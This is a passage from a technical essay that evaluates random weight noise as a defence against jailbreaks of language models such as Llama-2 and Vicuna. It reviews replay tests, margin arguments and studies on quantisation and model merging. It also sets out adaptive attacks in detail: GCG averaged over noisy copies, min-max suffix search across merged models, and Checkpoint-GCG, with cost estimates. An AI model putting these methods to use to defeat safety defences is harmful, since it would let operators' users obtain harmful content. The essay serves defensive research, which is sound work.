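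Comparing each prompt with itself is a fairer test, because Peng and colleagues used the same prompts at every noise level. Suppose that noise really made no difference overall, and was as likely to rescue a failed prompt as to stop a working one. If $k$ prompts change their outcome, the chance that all of them change in the same direction is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

In the best case for the defence, noise stops all four working prompts and makes neither of the other two work. Then $k = 4$ and $p = 0.125$, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Peng and colleagues also tested about 20 noise levels, and the best of that many results will tend to overstate the defence's effect. When they call some perturbed models "significantly safer", they mean that the difference is large, not that it is statistically significant.

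The results for these six prompts still hold. Deterministic sampling gives the same reply every time, so a prompt that stopped working at some α would fail again on the same perturbed model. The results are harder to generalise to other prompts and other noise.

JailbreakBench had recorded all six prompts as successes, including the two that failed without noise. Peng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that JailbreakBench judged replies with Llama Guard, while Peng and colleagues searched them for refusal phrases. Chao and colleagues found that keyword detection missed 16% of real jailbreaks. If the refusal-phrase search missed jailbreaks independently at that rate, it would have about a one in four chance of missing at least two of six. Differences in the system prompt, chat formatting or software could also have changed the replies.

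If a third of the prompts stopped working because of an incidental difference in set-up, then these prompts are fragile in general, and weight noise may be one of many small changes that would break them. A control experiment could test this by keeping the weights fixed and making a harmless change to the formatting.

### The Vicuna result

Vicuna is much easier to jailbreak than LLaMA2, so the archive had far more prompts for it. If Peng and colleagues used all 140, the margin of error on an ASR near 50% would be about eight points either way, small enough to detect a large drop. The Vicuna result is statistically stronger than the LLaMA2 result, but they give it only one sentence, noting that the sensitivity "is not unique to LLaMA2".

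The archive's prompts targeted the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, but Peng and colleagues ran them on the 7-billion-parameter one. Any prompt that worked there before they added noise had already transferred to a different set of weights. The Vicuna curve therefore doesn't show what happens when noise shifts a model away from the exact weights a prompt was built against. Only the Llama-2 curve shows that, and it is based on six prompts.

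Peng and colleagues repeated the Vicuna test with Llama-2's system prompt, which tells the model not to include harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna's own system prompt asks for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and doesn't mention safety. The switch lowered the ASR across the region around Vicuna's weights, but the rate stayed above 20%, by the reading of the axis above.

The new instructions may have made Vicuna more cautious, but replacing the system prompt also changed the text around each stored jailbreak prompt, which alone might have disrupted some of them. The VISAGE scores, which cover plain harmful requests, give some support to this second explanation. Llama-2's system prompt raised Vicuna-7B-v1.5's score from 77.37 to 81.62, and a role-play prompt that ordered the model to be "absolutely obedient" raised it to 81.61, so the content of the instructions can't fully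 explain the effect. Running the jailbreaks again with a neutral system prompt of similar length would help to separate the two effects.

### Prompts selected for success

JailbreakBench's archive keeps the prompts that worked. For PAIR on Vicuna, for example, it lists 82 submitted prompts and 82 jailbreaks. Testing these prompts on a perturbed model is biased towards finding that noise helps, because a prompt that worked on the original model can only keep working or fail.

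An operator also needs to know whether noise makes failed attacks succeed. Against Llama-2, GCG failed on 98 of the 100 requests and PAIR failed on 96, for a total of 194 failures. If noise turned 2% of these into successes, the attacker would gain about four working prompts, as many as Peng and colleagues started with. The defence could then stop every stored jailbreak without reducing the number of harmful answers.

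Nobody has measured how often noise makes a failed jailbreak prompt succeed, but it is plausible. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 began to answer a plain request about computer viruses that it had refused without noise. A failed jailbreak prompt presumably brings the model closer to complying than a plain request does, so it may need less noise to succeed. To find out, researchers would have to keep the prompts from failed attacks and run those on the perturbed models too.

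### Safer models exist, but is a random one safer?

Peng and colleagues word their conclusion carefully. In the section on jailbreaks, they write that "there exists certain perturbed models that are significantly safer than the aligned model." In symbols, for some noise scale $\alpha$ and some direction $\hat{d}$,

$$S(\theta + \alpha\hat{d}) < S(\theta),$$

where $S$ is the ASR. The instructions for their code put it more broadly, describing jailbreak prompts as very sensitive to even small changes in the weights.

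An operator who uses the defence doesn't get to pick a perturbed model from the plot. They settle on a noise scale beforehand and take whichever direction the random number generator produces. For the defence to reduce the share of stored prompts that work, the average over directions has to be lower at that one noise scale:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{d}}\big[S(\theta + \alpha\hat{d})\big] < S(\theta).$$

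Some perturbed models can easily block every prompt without the average ASR falling. Suppose that at α = 0.1, one perturbation direction in five blocked all six of Llama-2's prompts and the other four each let five through. The average ASR would be 66.7%, the same as before perturbation.

The 20 steps in the experiment lie along a single line, so the models at α = 0.10 and α = 0.15 contain the same random numbers at slightly different sizes. Strictly speaking, each plot therefore tests one random draw, not 20. If every draw either helps or doesn't, one helpful draw is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as few as 5% of all draws being helpful. Counting the two sides of the plot as separate draws, and assuming both helped, would raise that lower bound only to 22%.

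The smallest nonzero noise in the experiment is about α = 0.05, so the plots don't show whether the prompts would also fail at 0.01, where the defence would do less damage to the model's other abilities. Peng and colleagues also don't say whether they used the same random direction here as in their tests with plain harmful requests, so we can't check whether the particular models that blocked the jailbreaks also kept refusing those requests.

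Directly after these results, Peng and colleagues suggest using noise as a defence: "A naive defense method is to perturb the model weights before generating the response." The same sentence appears beneath the two plots in the slides. They did not build the defence. They didn't choose a noise scale, draw new noise for each response or measure how often the resulting system gave harmful answers. They added that attackers could respond with stronger prompts.

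### How the judge could have affected the curves

When Chao and colleagues tested keyword detection on 100 exchanges, it missed 16% of real jailbreaks and flagged 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. The two kinds of error affect different parts of the curves.

At the ends of the range, around α = ±0.5, keyword detection counts Llama-2's broken text as successful attacks, so a high ASR there doesn't show how well a jailbreak works. If anything, this error makes the defence look weaker than it is. It raises the ASR when the attacker has obtained nothing, so it can't explain a drop in ASR near the centre.

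A drop in ASR could come from the opposite error, counting a harmful answer as a refusal because it includes a warning. If noise added such a warning to one of Llama-2's harmful replies, the measured ASR would fall by 16.7 points even though the attacker would still get the harmful answer.

Peng and colleagues used a second judge to check the safety basin, but they report no such check for the jailbreak prompts. Adding one would take little work, because their code saves the model's replies and another judge could score them without running the model again. For Llama-2, a person could read all the replies, since six prompts at 20 or so noise levels produce only about 120.

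With deterministic sampling, a prompt counts as a failed jailbreak if the model's most probable reply is a refusal, even when a harmful answer is nearly as probable. Many chat services choose words with some randomness, so a user who sent the same prompt several times might still get the harmful answer.

### Replications and related experiments

There appears to be no published replication of the replay test, and no larger test of random weight noise on GCG or PAIR prompts. Later work has mostly used Peng and colleagues' method to study fine-tuning. *AsFT* used it to preserve safety, and *HarmRLVR* (2025) used it to examine an attack that retrains a model to be harmful. The retraining almost completely flattened the safety basin of a model whose ASR had been 2.5% without noise, but this result doesn't show whether noise stops a jailbreak prompt.

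*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports the experiment with the most similar attacks. It takes successful prompts from GCG, PAIR and three other attacks on Llama, Vicuna and Qwen models, and adds noise to the prompt, to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model) or to the activations in a middle layer. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't substitute for a replication, but its method of sorting replies would suit one. As the noise grows, it records whether the model refuses, carries on unaffected or produces gibberish, which avoids counting broken text as a successful attack.

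*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies random weight noise as a defence against a different threat from GCG and PAIR. In that attack, someone publishes a model that behaves well until a user quantises it (stores its weights at lower precision to save memory). In one version, quantisation raised the share of harmful replies by as much as 85.5 percentage points. Gaussian noise can disrupt the attack, and the best amount was about 0.001 per weight for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.0001 for Llama-3.1-8B.

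Those amounts don't carry over to jailbreak prompts, because the quantisation attack depends on tiny rounding differences that a little noise can disrupt. But the amounts differed tenfold between the two models. If the best noise level for stopping jailbreaks varied as much, an operator couldn't reuse Llama-2's value of α on another model.

A larger replay test on Vicuna would take little computation. Testing 140 prompts with 100 random directions and three noise scales would require 42,000 replies. At 150 tokens each, the JailbreakBench default, that is 6.3 million tokens, which a graphics processor generating 2,000 tokens per second would produce in a little under an hour. All 140 prompts can share each draw of noise, so the test would not need a separate copy of the model for every user. The same altered models could also answer plain harmful requests and ordinary questions, and reporting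 GCG and PAIR separately would take no extra computation.

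## Why would a small change in the weights stop a prompt that worked?

Weight perturbation is useful only if noise disrupts jailbreaks more than refusals. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a little noise left refusals of plain harmful requests intact while some jailbreak prompts stopped working. One explanation is that the model refuses a plain request by a wide margin, whereas a jailbreak only just succeeds. A small disturbance could then make the model refuse the jailbreak prompt without making it answer plain harmful requests. Nobody has measured these margins under weight noise, so the evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that changed the model in other ways but kept the prompt the same.

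### The margin argument

Suppose that the model opens its reply either by agreeing or by refusing. Define the compliance score of a prompt $x$ as

$$m(x, \theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{agree} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x).$$

With deterministic sampling, the model agrees when the score is above zero and refuses when it is below. The margin is the distance from zero. If the operator adds noise $\delta$ to the weights, the new score is approximately

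$$m(x, \theta + \delta) \approx m(x, \theta) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves as the weights move. The term $g \cdot \delta$ adds up billions of small random contributions and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Its standard deviation is

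$$\sigma = \alpha \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2 \, \|g_i\|^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the root-mean-square weight in layer $i$ and $g_i$ is that layer's part of the gradient. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles $\sigma$. The curvature term grows with $\alpha^2$, and its average can be above or below zero.

For example, if the noise has $\sigma = 1$ and we ignore the curvature, a jailbreak with a score of 0.5 fails whenever the noise lowers its score by more than 0.5, which happens in 31% of draws. A jailbreak with a score of 3 fails in 0.1% of draws. A plain harmful request with a score of −6 gets a harmful answer in about one draw in a billion.

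This explains how jailbreaks could fail while refusals hold, but it isn't enough to give the operator a defence. A prompt that narrowly failed on the original model, with a score of −0.5, would succeed in 31% of noise draws. If the attacker has as many narrow failures as narrow successes, the noise creates as many jailbreaks as it stops. Noise reduces the total number of jailbreaks only if the curvature lowers scores on average.

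There is some reason to expect this for GCG, which searches for the suffix with the best result on one exact set of weights. The winner is likely to be a suffix that those weights happen to suit unusually well, so moving them in almost any direction would tend to lower its score. This is a form of overfitting. The table shows what happens in the example if the curvature also lowers every score by 1 on average:

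| Prompt | Score without noise | Chance of a harmful answer, no curvature | Chance of a harmful answer, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong jailbreak | 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Weak jailbreak | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Narrow failure | −0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Doubling $\alpha$ would raise $\sigma$ to 2 and increase the average drop to 4, so the strong jailbreak would work in only 31% of draws. All these scores are made up for illustration.

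The same reasoning suggests that noise should make plain harmful requests more likely to succeed, because developers tuned the weights to make the model refuse them. But refusal rates stay roughly constant within the safety basin, which suggests that the model refuses these requests by enough of a margin that small amounts of noise don't change the outcome. The approximation only holds for small changes, so it can't predict where the basin ends.

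Peng and colleagues found that when they removed the system prompt from Vicuna-7B-v1.3, some slightly perturbed versions resisted plain harmful requests better than the original. They suggest that Vicuna's training rarely included conversations without a system prompt. Nobody had optimised these requests against Vicuna's weights, so an attack's overfitting to them can't be the only reason that perturbation reduces compliance.

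### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers proposed a similar explanation for attacks on image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture makes a network mislabel it. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made 500 altered copies of a network by changing the activation of a small share of its neurons. They kept only copies that retained at least 90% of the original's accuracy, then counted how often those copies gave an image a different label from the original.

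With the smallest alteration that Wang and colleagues report for handwritten digits, an average of 1.3% of the altered copies of the model gave an ordinary image a new label. For images made by five different attacks, the averages ranged from 12% to 51%. Other kinds of alteration, including Gaussian noise on the weights, gave consistent results. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks changing an image as little as possible, which leaves it so close to the boundary between two labels that a slight shift of the boundary changes its label.

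Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. The most stable digits came from an attack that explicitly minimises the change to the image, and they got a new label from 12% of the copies, compared with 48% for a cruder attack that doesn't minimise the change. Ordinary digits that the network mislabelled without any attack got a new label from 15% of the copies. A network's mistakes may therefore be fragile whether or not anyone optimised the input. If language models behave similarly, noise could stop PAIR's prompts as well as GCG's.

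### Are GCG suffixes more fragile than PAIR prompts?

If PAIR's prompts depend less on the exact weights than GCG's suffixes do, noise should stop fewer of them. However, PAIR stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so its prompts could have small margins. GCG can keep lowering its loss after the model has started to comply, which could give its suffixes larger margins. The claim that GCG suffixes are more fragile under weight noise is therefore an untested hypothesis.

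The closest measurement comes from quantised models. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) made GCG and PAIR prompts for 56 harmful requests on Vicuna-13B, then ran them unchanged on versions compressed with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Both methods change the weights but are designed to keep the model's outputs close to the original's, so they probably disturb the model less than random noise of the same size would.

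| Prompts and judge | Original | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, human raters | 92.9% | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| PAIR, human raters | 94.6% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| GCG, full compliance according to GPT | 41.1% | 62.5% | 32.1% |
| PAIR, full compliance according to GPT | 60.7% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Plain requests, human raters | 33.9% | 44.6% | 39.3% |

According to the human raters, quantisation reduced GCG's successes by about half and PAIR's by about 30%. On the AWQ model, PAIR prompts worked for 37 of the 56 requests and GCG prompts for 24. These figures support the hypothesis, but the GPT judge's ratings conflict with them and show GCG becoming more successful on the AWQ model. The judge rated more GCG replies as fully compliant than the human raters counted as successes of any kind, so the human figures seem more reliable here. Belkhiter and colleagues describe GCG as a universal attack, which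 usually means one suffix for many requests. If they used only one suffix, the GCG result is weak evidence about suffixes in general.

Both attacks succeeded more often when Belkhiter and colleagues ran them afresh on the AWQ model than in the replay test. Human raters judged that GCG succeeded 66.1% of the time and PAIR 85.7%. Much of the drop in the replay test therefore came from using prompts made for different weights, rather than from the quantised model being safer. The quantised model answered more plain harmful requests than the original did.

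### Replaying suffixes through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers use to study what a model is computing. It rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The reconstruction is imperfect, so inserting a sparse autoencoder into a model slightly changes what the later layers receive. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) made this kind of insertion without changing the model's own weights.

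GCG suffixes made on the original Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 58.8% on that model. With an autoencoder inserted at layer 19, the same suffixes worked 32.4% of the time. None worked with it at layer 7, while at layer 23 the rate was 59.6%, about the same as on the original. Depth alone doesn't explain this pattern. An earlier disturbance passes through more layers, which might make it more disruptive, but the rate at layer 3 was 31.6%, higher than at layer 7.

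The size of the disturbance mattered too. On Gemma-2 9B, 77.3% of the suffixes worked without an autoencoder. An autoencoder that used about 310 features at a time reduced this to 21.2%, and one that used 11, which gives a much cruder reconstruction, reduced it to 0.9%. The margin argument predicts this, since a larger disturbance can overcome larger margins.

Saiyed and colleagues tested whether running GCG for longer produces suffixes that survive more often, as it should if small margins were the whole explanation. They gave the attack three times as many steps on 50 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of the suffixes still worked through the autoencoder, the same share as before. On Gemma-2 9B, the share fell from 10% to 4%, a difference of only three requests. Overfitting to the original model explains this lack of improvement more easily than the attack stopping too early.

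The autoencoder's errors aren't random, though, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the effect of weight noise. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activations that text normally produces, and may discard the unusual ones that a string of gibberish depends on. Random noise doesn't affect unusual activations in particular, so it would probably need to be larger to stop as many suffixes.

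In the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder also weakened the model's refusals. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 49.5% to 22.5%, but the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 18.8% to 26.1%, so the suffixes no longer gave the attacker any advantage. An operator who tested only the stored suffixes would have seen a large improvement and missed the weaker refusals.

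### What makes a jailbreak transfer

A perturbed model is effectively a new model similar to the original, so research on how jailbreaks transfer between models is relevant. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They define a prompt's strength on a model as the mean of its ten scores, which roughly measures its margin.

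To compare two models, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. They counted models as more similar when more of these neighbours matched. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak prompt's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other, and this relationship was not weak for any highly similar pair. Training one model on another's replies to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them.

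This supports the idea that a prompt's margin determines whether it survives, but it counts against the defence. A copy of a model with a little noise in its weights is presumably more similar to the original than most separately released models are to each other, so strong jailbreaks should keep working on it. Small amounts of noise would mainly stop weak jailbreaks. The stored prompts for Llama-2 may well have been weak, since two of the six failed before Peng and colleagues added any noise.

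Earlier work found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. To study what strong GCG suffixes do inside a model, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-13B. They measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from refusal.

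Suffixes with a stronger push were much more likely to work on requests they weren't made for. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama-2 and about 3.6 on Llama-3.2-1B. When Ball and colleagues considered several factors together, the push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the refusal triggered by the request alone mattered more.

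Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model. Researchers could measure the push on perturbed models to check whether it also determines if a suffix still works after the weights change. If it does, the push would be a practical measure of a suffix's margin. An attacker could also aim for a stronger push. When Ball and colleagues added this goal to GCG's objective, the share of request-suffix combinations that succeeded on Llama-3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

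Transfer between models also depends on the target. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama-3.2, which is harder to jailbreak. A suffix that overcomes strong refusals may be more than strong enough for a model with weaker ones. If a particular draw of noise weakens a model's refusals, stored jailbreaks could work better on the perturbed model than on the original.

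### Changing the weights can also make a failed prompt work

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, adapted GCG to search for a single suffix that fails on Qwen3-4B at full precision but works on its 4-bit version. They tested the suffix on requests they had not used in the search.

The effect was modest. According to a language-model judge, the 4-bit model complied with harmful requests about eight percentage points more often than the full model even without the suffix. The suffix widened the gap to about 14 points, mostly because the full model refused more often. Keyword detection showed a much larger gap, but many of the 4-bit model's replies only appeared to comply and contained little harmful content. The study covers one model family, gives no confidence intervals, and does not include a search for suffixes that work only on the full model.

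Quantisation changes the weights by an amount comparable to the noise in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Agnihotri and colleagues ran their search on a copy of the model with the weights rounded in groups of 128. If the weights in a group follow a bell curve, they span about 5.2 standard deviations, and 16 levels divide that range into 15 steps of 0.35 standard deviations each. The standard deviation of the rounding error is the step size divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or 0.10 of the weights' standard deviation, which corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.1$.

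An attacker can predict how rounding will change the weights and search for a suffix that exploits the change. If the weights are altered with secret random noise, the attacker can't target the exact altered weights in the same way, and a suffix that failed on the original weights would have to start working by chance or work across many draws of the noise. But the eight-point gap appeared on plain requests, without any attack, so adding noise could cause a similar rise in harmful answers.

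## Does the defence hold against a GCG attacker who plans for the noise?

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers could make prompts that target the original model and several perturbed ones at once. No published work appears to test this attack on a language model with noisy weights. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on families of closely related language models and from older work on image classifiers, and most of it favours the attacker.

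### Averaging over the noise

Ordinary GCG looks for the suffix with the smallest loss on one set of weights. An attacker who plans for the noise would instead minimise the average loss over random draws:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{d}}\big[-\log p_{\theta + \alpha\hat{d}}(y \mid q \oplus x)\big].$$

As before, $q$ is the request, $x$ is the suffix, $y$ is the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, and $\hat{d}$ is a random direction rescaled to each layer. The attacker can't average over every possible draw of the noise, so they would make $K$ noisy copies of the model and average the loss over those. GCG needs little modification for this, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Zou and colleagues did much the same when they optimised suffixes over several models.

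Averaging the loss over noisy copies of the model can change which suffix GCG selects. Suppose one suffix gives the agreeable opening a probability of 0.9 on the original model and on 60% of noisy copies, but only 0.01 on the other 40%. A second suffix gives it a probability of 0.6 everywhere. On the original model, the first suffix has a loss of 0.11 and the second 0.51, so ordinary GCG selects the first. Averaged over the noisy copies, the first suffix's loss rises to 1.91 while the second's stays at 0.51. The logarithm heavily penalises very low probabilities, so averaging favours suffixes with enough margin to keep working on nearly all the copies.

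For small amounts of noise, we can write the penalty out. A draw and its negative are equally likely, so the first-order effects cancel and leave

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i r_i^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the root-mean-square weight in layer $i$, $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The extra term penalises the overfitting that may explain why weight noise stops ordinary GCG prompts.

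The strength of the defence therefore depends on the best suffix anyone could find for the noisy model:

$$\max_x \; \Pr_{\hat{d}}\big[\text{the model with weights } \theta + \alpha\hat{d} \text{ answers } q \oplus x\big].$$

A replay test gives only a lower bound on this maximum, which can be near one even if every replayed prompt fails.

### What the attack would cost

Running every GCG step on ten noisy copies of the model would take nearly 20 hours per request, ten times what Chao and colleagues measured for a single model. A faster version would draw one new copy at each step and test all of that step's candidate suffixes on it. Each step would take about as long as it does on a single model, but the search would be noisier and might need more steps.

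Before using a suffix, the attacker could also test it on 20 noisy copies that played no part in the search. If it worked on all 20, the attacker could be 95% confident that it would work on at least 86% of all noise draws. The attacker can do all of this on their own hardware, without sending the operator any messages.

Researchers could run the same test without great expense. Attacking Vicuna on all 100 JailbreakBench requests, using ten noisy copies of the model at each step, would take about 2,000 processor-hours, or ten days on a server with eight processors. They would need to measure success on noise draws that the attack never used, and at a noise scale where the model still refuses plain harmful requests.

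### Suffixes that work across merged models

The closest experiment concerns model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of a model by adding up their weight changes. If $\theta_0$ is the shared starting model and $\Delta_k$ is the change that fine-tuning on task $k$ made to its weights, the merged model is

$$\theta(c) = \theta_0 + \sum_k c_k \Delta_k,$$

where the coefficients $c_k$ set how much of each version goes into the mix. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, asked whether one suffix could jailbreak merged models that the attacker had never seen.

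The experiments used six chat models, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. In each test, the target was a merger of two of a model's five fine-tuned versions, and the attacker could merge the other three. The attacker knew the starting model but did not have the target's weights or the two versions merged to make it. The merged models refused almost all plain harmful requests.

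The attack alternates between improving the suffix on the current merged model and changing the mix to the one that best resists that suffix:

$$\min_x \max_c \; \mathcal{L}(x, \theta(c)).$$

This is a worst-case version of the averaged objective. Unlike GCG's loss, its loss also measures how far the suffix shifts the model's activations along a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the main experiments, the search used random edits to the text instead of gradients.

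The table shows success rates in per cent. The first three columns of results are for unseen merged models, and the last gives the mean for five ordinary fine-tuned models.

| Starting model | GCG on the starting model | Zhe and colleagues' search, random mixes | Same search, hardest mix | Hardest-mix suffixes on fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 32.4 | 65.8 | 37.8 |
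| Llama-2-13B | 11.0 | 35.7 | 61.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.4 | 39.6 | 68.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16.3 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 19.8 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 23.5 | 57.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |

GCG suffixes made on the starting model worked in 11.0% to 23.5% of cases, while suffixes made against the hardest mix worked in 61.3% to 89.1%. We can't attribute the whole difference to planning for a range of weights, because the loss, the search method and the models available to the attacker also changed. When Zhe and colleagues used a gradient-based search like GCG's in their attack, its success rate on Llama-2-7B was 53.2%.

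Comparing random mixes with the hardest mix is cleaner, because only the choice of weights differs. Searching for the hardest mix added 9 to 33 percentage points. Random mixes are the closer parallel to averaging over noise, and they did reasonably well on DeepSeek and Qwen but much less well on the Llama models. An attacker who only averaged over random draws of noise might therefore get a weaker suffix than one who concentrated on the draws that are hardest to attack.

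That attacker couldn't copy the worst-case step exactly, though, because a merger of three models has only three coefficients to adjust, while weight noise can point in billions of directions. Chen and colleagues found that the most damaging direction ruins the model itself, so the attacker couldn't find a suffix that survived it and would have no use for one. A practical substitute would be to draw a batch of noisy copies and optimise the suffix against the most resistant ones.

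The success rates also depend on the judge, which is a language model. Two people read 50 of the replies from merged Llama-2-7B models that the judge had counted as successful, and rated 34 as specific, usable harmful content. The other 16 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete, and none of the 50 were gibberish.

### How much came from the choice of surrogate

A surrogate is the model on which an attacker develops a prompt meant for another model. GCG started at a disadvantage in the main comparison because its surrogate was the starting model, while the new attack used merged models. Zhe and colleagues therefore reran GCG on merged models, with about as much computation as their own attack:

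| Surrogate for GCG | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.7% | 17.4% | 19.8% |
| One merged model | 34.0% | 22.0% | 48.4% |
| Three merged models | 41.6% | 29.8% | 53.1% |

The closest thing in the study to GCG with an averaged objective is the step from one merged model to three, which added five to eight points. Both versions had the same total budget, so optimising over several models helped even without extra computation.

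Some of that gain may have come from surrogates that shared a fine-tuned component with the target, which would have made the attack easier. Zhe and colleagues say they built the three surrogates from disjoint sets of three tasks, but that would take nine tasks and they had only five, so at least some of the surrogates probably did share a component with the target.

On Llama-2 and Qwen, switching from the starting model to one merged model helped the attacker more than adding two further merged models. A different computing budget may explain part of this difference, but a surrogate that resembles the target should help in any case. The attacker might not get the same gain against weight noise. Random noise scatters models evenly around the original weights, so the original is already the natural surrogate, and replacing it with any single noisy copy would help less.

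### Why merged models are not noisy models

The merged models differ only along a few directions, which fine-tuning selected because they kept the model working. A suffix has to tolerate changes only along those directions, whereas Gaussian noise changes every weight independently. Zhe and colleagues also don't report how far apart the merged models are, so their differences can't be compared with a particular value of $\alpha$.

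It isn't obvious whether noisy models or merged models are harder to attack. Noise may disturb a suffix in more ways, but its draws are statistically alike, so an attacker can learn a lot about the rest from a modest sample. Merged models can differ in more systematic ways. Averaged over four merging methods, suffixes for Llama-2-7B worked in 64% to 76% of cases on nine of the ten task combinations, but in only 44% on the combination of a mathematics model and a programming model. Zhe and colleagues suggest that this target may have been in a different region from the surrogates.

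The results on ordinary fine-tuned models suggest the same limitation. The suffixes succeeded on 27% to 51% of attempts, much less often than on the merged models, even though both kinds of model shared a starting point. A suffix that works on one family of weights doesn't necessarily work on a neighbouring one. This would protect an operator who kept the method of drawing the noise secret, but an adaptive attacker knows the method and can sample from the same family.

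In a side experiment closer to weight noise, Zhe and colleagues rounded the merged Llama-2 models' weights to four bits and reran the suffixes. Across six merging methods, the success rate stayed within 1.4 points of the 16-bit rate. By the estimate in the previous section, rounding to four bits moves the weights about as much as noise with $\alpha \approx 0.1$, but the match is rough because this format spaces its levels differently.

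In Belkhiter and colleagues' replay test, by contrast, quantisation roughly halved the success of GCG prompts. The models, judges and attacks all differ between the two studies, and rounding errors are not Gaussian noise. Still, one would expect this contrast if suffixes optimised over a range of weights have larger margins than those optimised on a single model.

### Carrying a suffix from one version to the next

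An attacker can also approach a difficult model gradually. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested this mainly on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model will read. Developers can fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, first finds a suffix that works on the undefended model, then repairs it on successive versions saved during the fine-tuning, ending with the finished model.

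On a defended version of Llama-3-8B, GCG applied directly to the finished model succeeded on 6% of 50 samples, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG made little difference. Several published improvements to GCG reached at most 16% on the same model, while Checkpoint-GCG reached 88%. Testing only ordinary GCG would have made the defence look very effective.

Outside attackers rarely have the saved versions, but they may not need them. When Yang and colleagues made substitutes by blending the original and defended weights in different proportions, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 samples (95% interval: 70% to 97%). They also tried Checkpoint-GCG on jailbreaks, against a Llama-3-8B model with extra safety training, and found a much smaller gain, with the ASR rising from 56% to 68%. This ASR counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

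An attacker facing weight noise could do something similar by starting with no noise and increasing $\alpha$ in stages, repairing the suffix on a fresh set of noisy copies each time. Noise may be easier to adapt to than fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction chosen to make harmful outputs less likely, whereas small random noise is about as likely to help a suffix as to hurt it. For the same size of change, noise should therefore do less to stop a suffix, at least while the changes are small.

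Secrecy gives the noise an advantage that Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models lacked. In most of their experiments, the attacker had the finished model's weights and could use them to make the final changes to the suffix. With secret noise, the suffix has to work on weights the attacker has never seen.

In their one test of that kind, they developed a single suffix on the defended Llama-3-8B and tried it on a separately released model with newer versions of both Llama and the defence. It worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 0% for a suffix from ordinary GCG. Suffixes developed on Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to the Llama target at all. A noisy copy is presumably closer to its original than these two releases of Llama are to each other, so the 63.9% result is discouraging for an operator relying on secrecy alone.

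### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already tried random weights as a defence for image classifiers, and the early evidence looked much like Peng and colleagues' evidence on jailbreaks.

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of VGG19, a large image classifier. They used six attacks to alter 35,104 photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The noise restored the correct label for many of the altered photographs. When they scaled the noise to 3% of each weight, which is comparable in total size to $\alpha = 0.03$, the network still labelled over 99% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Adding noise to the photographs instead of the weights worked best overall.

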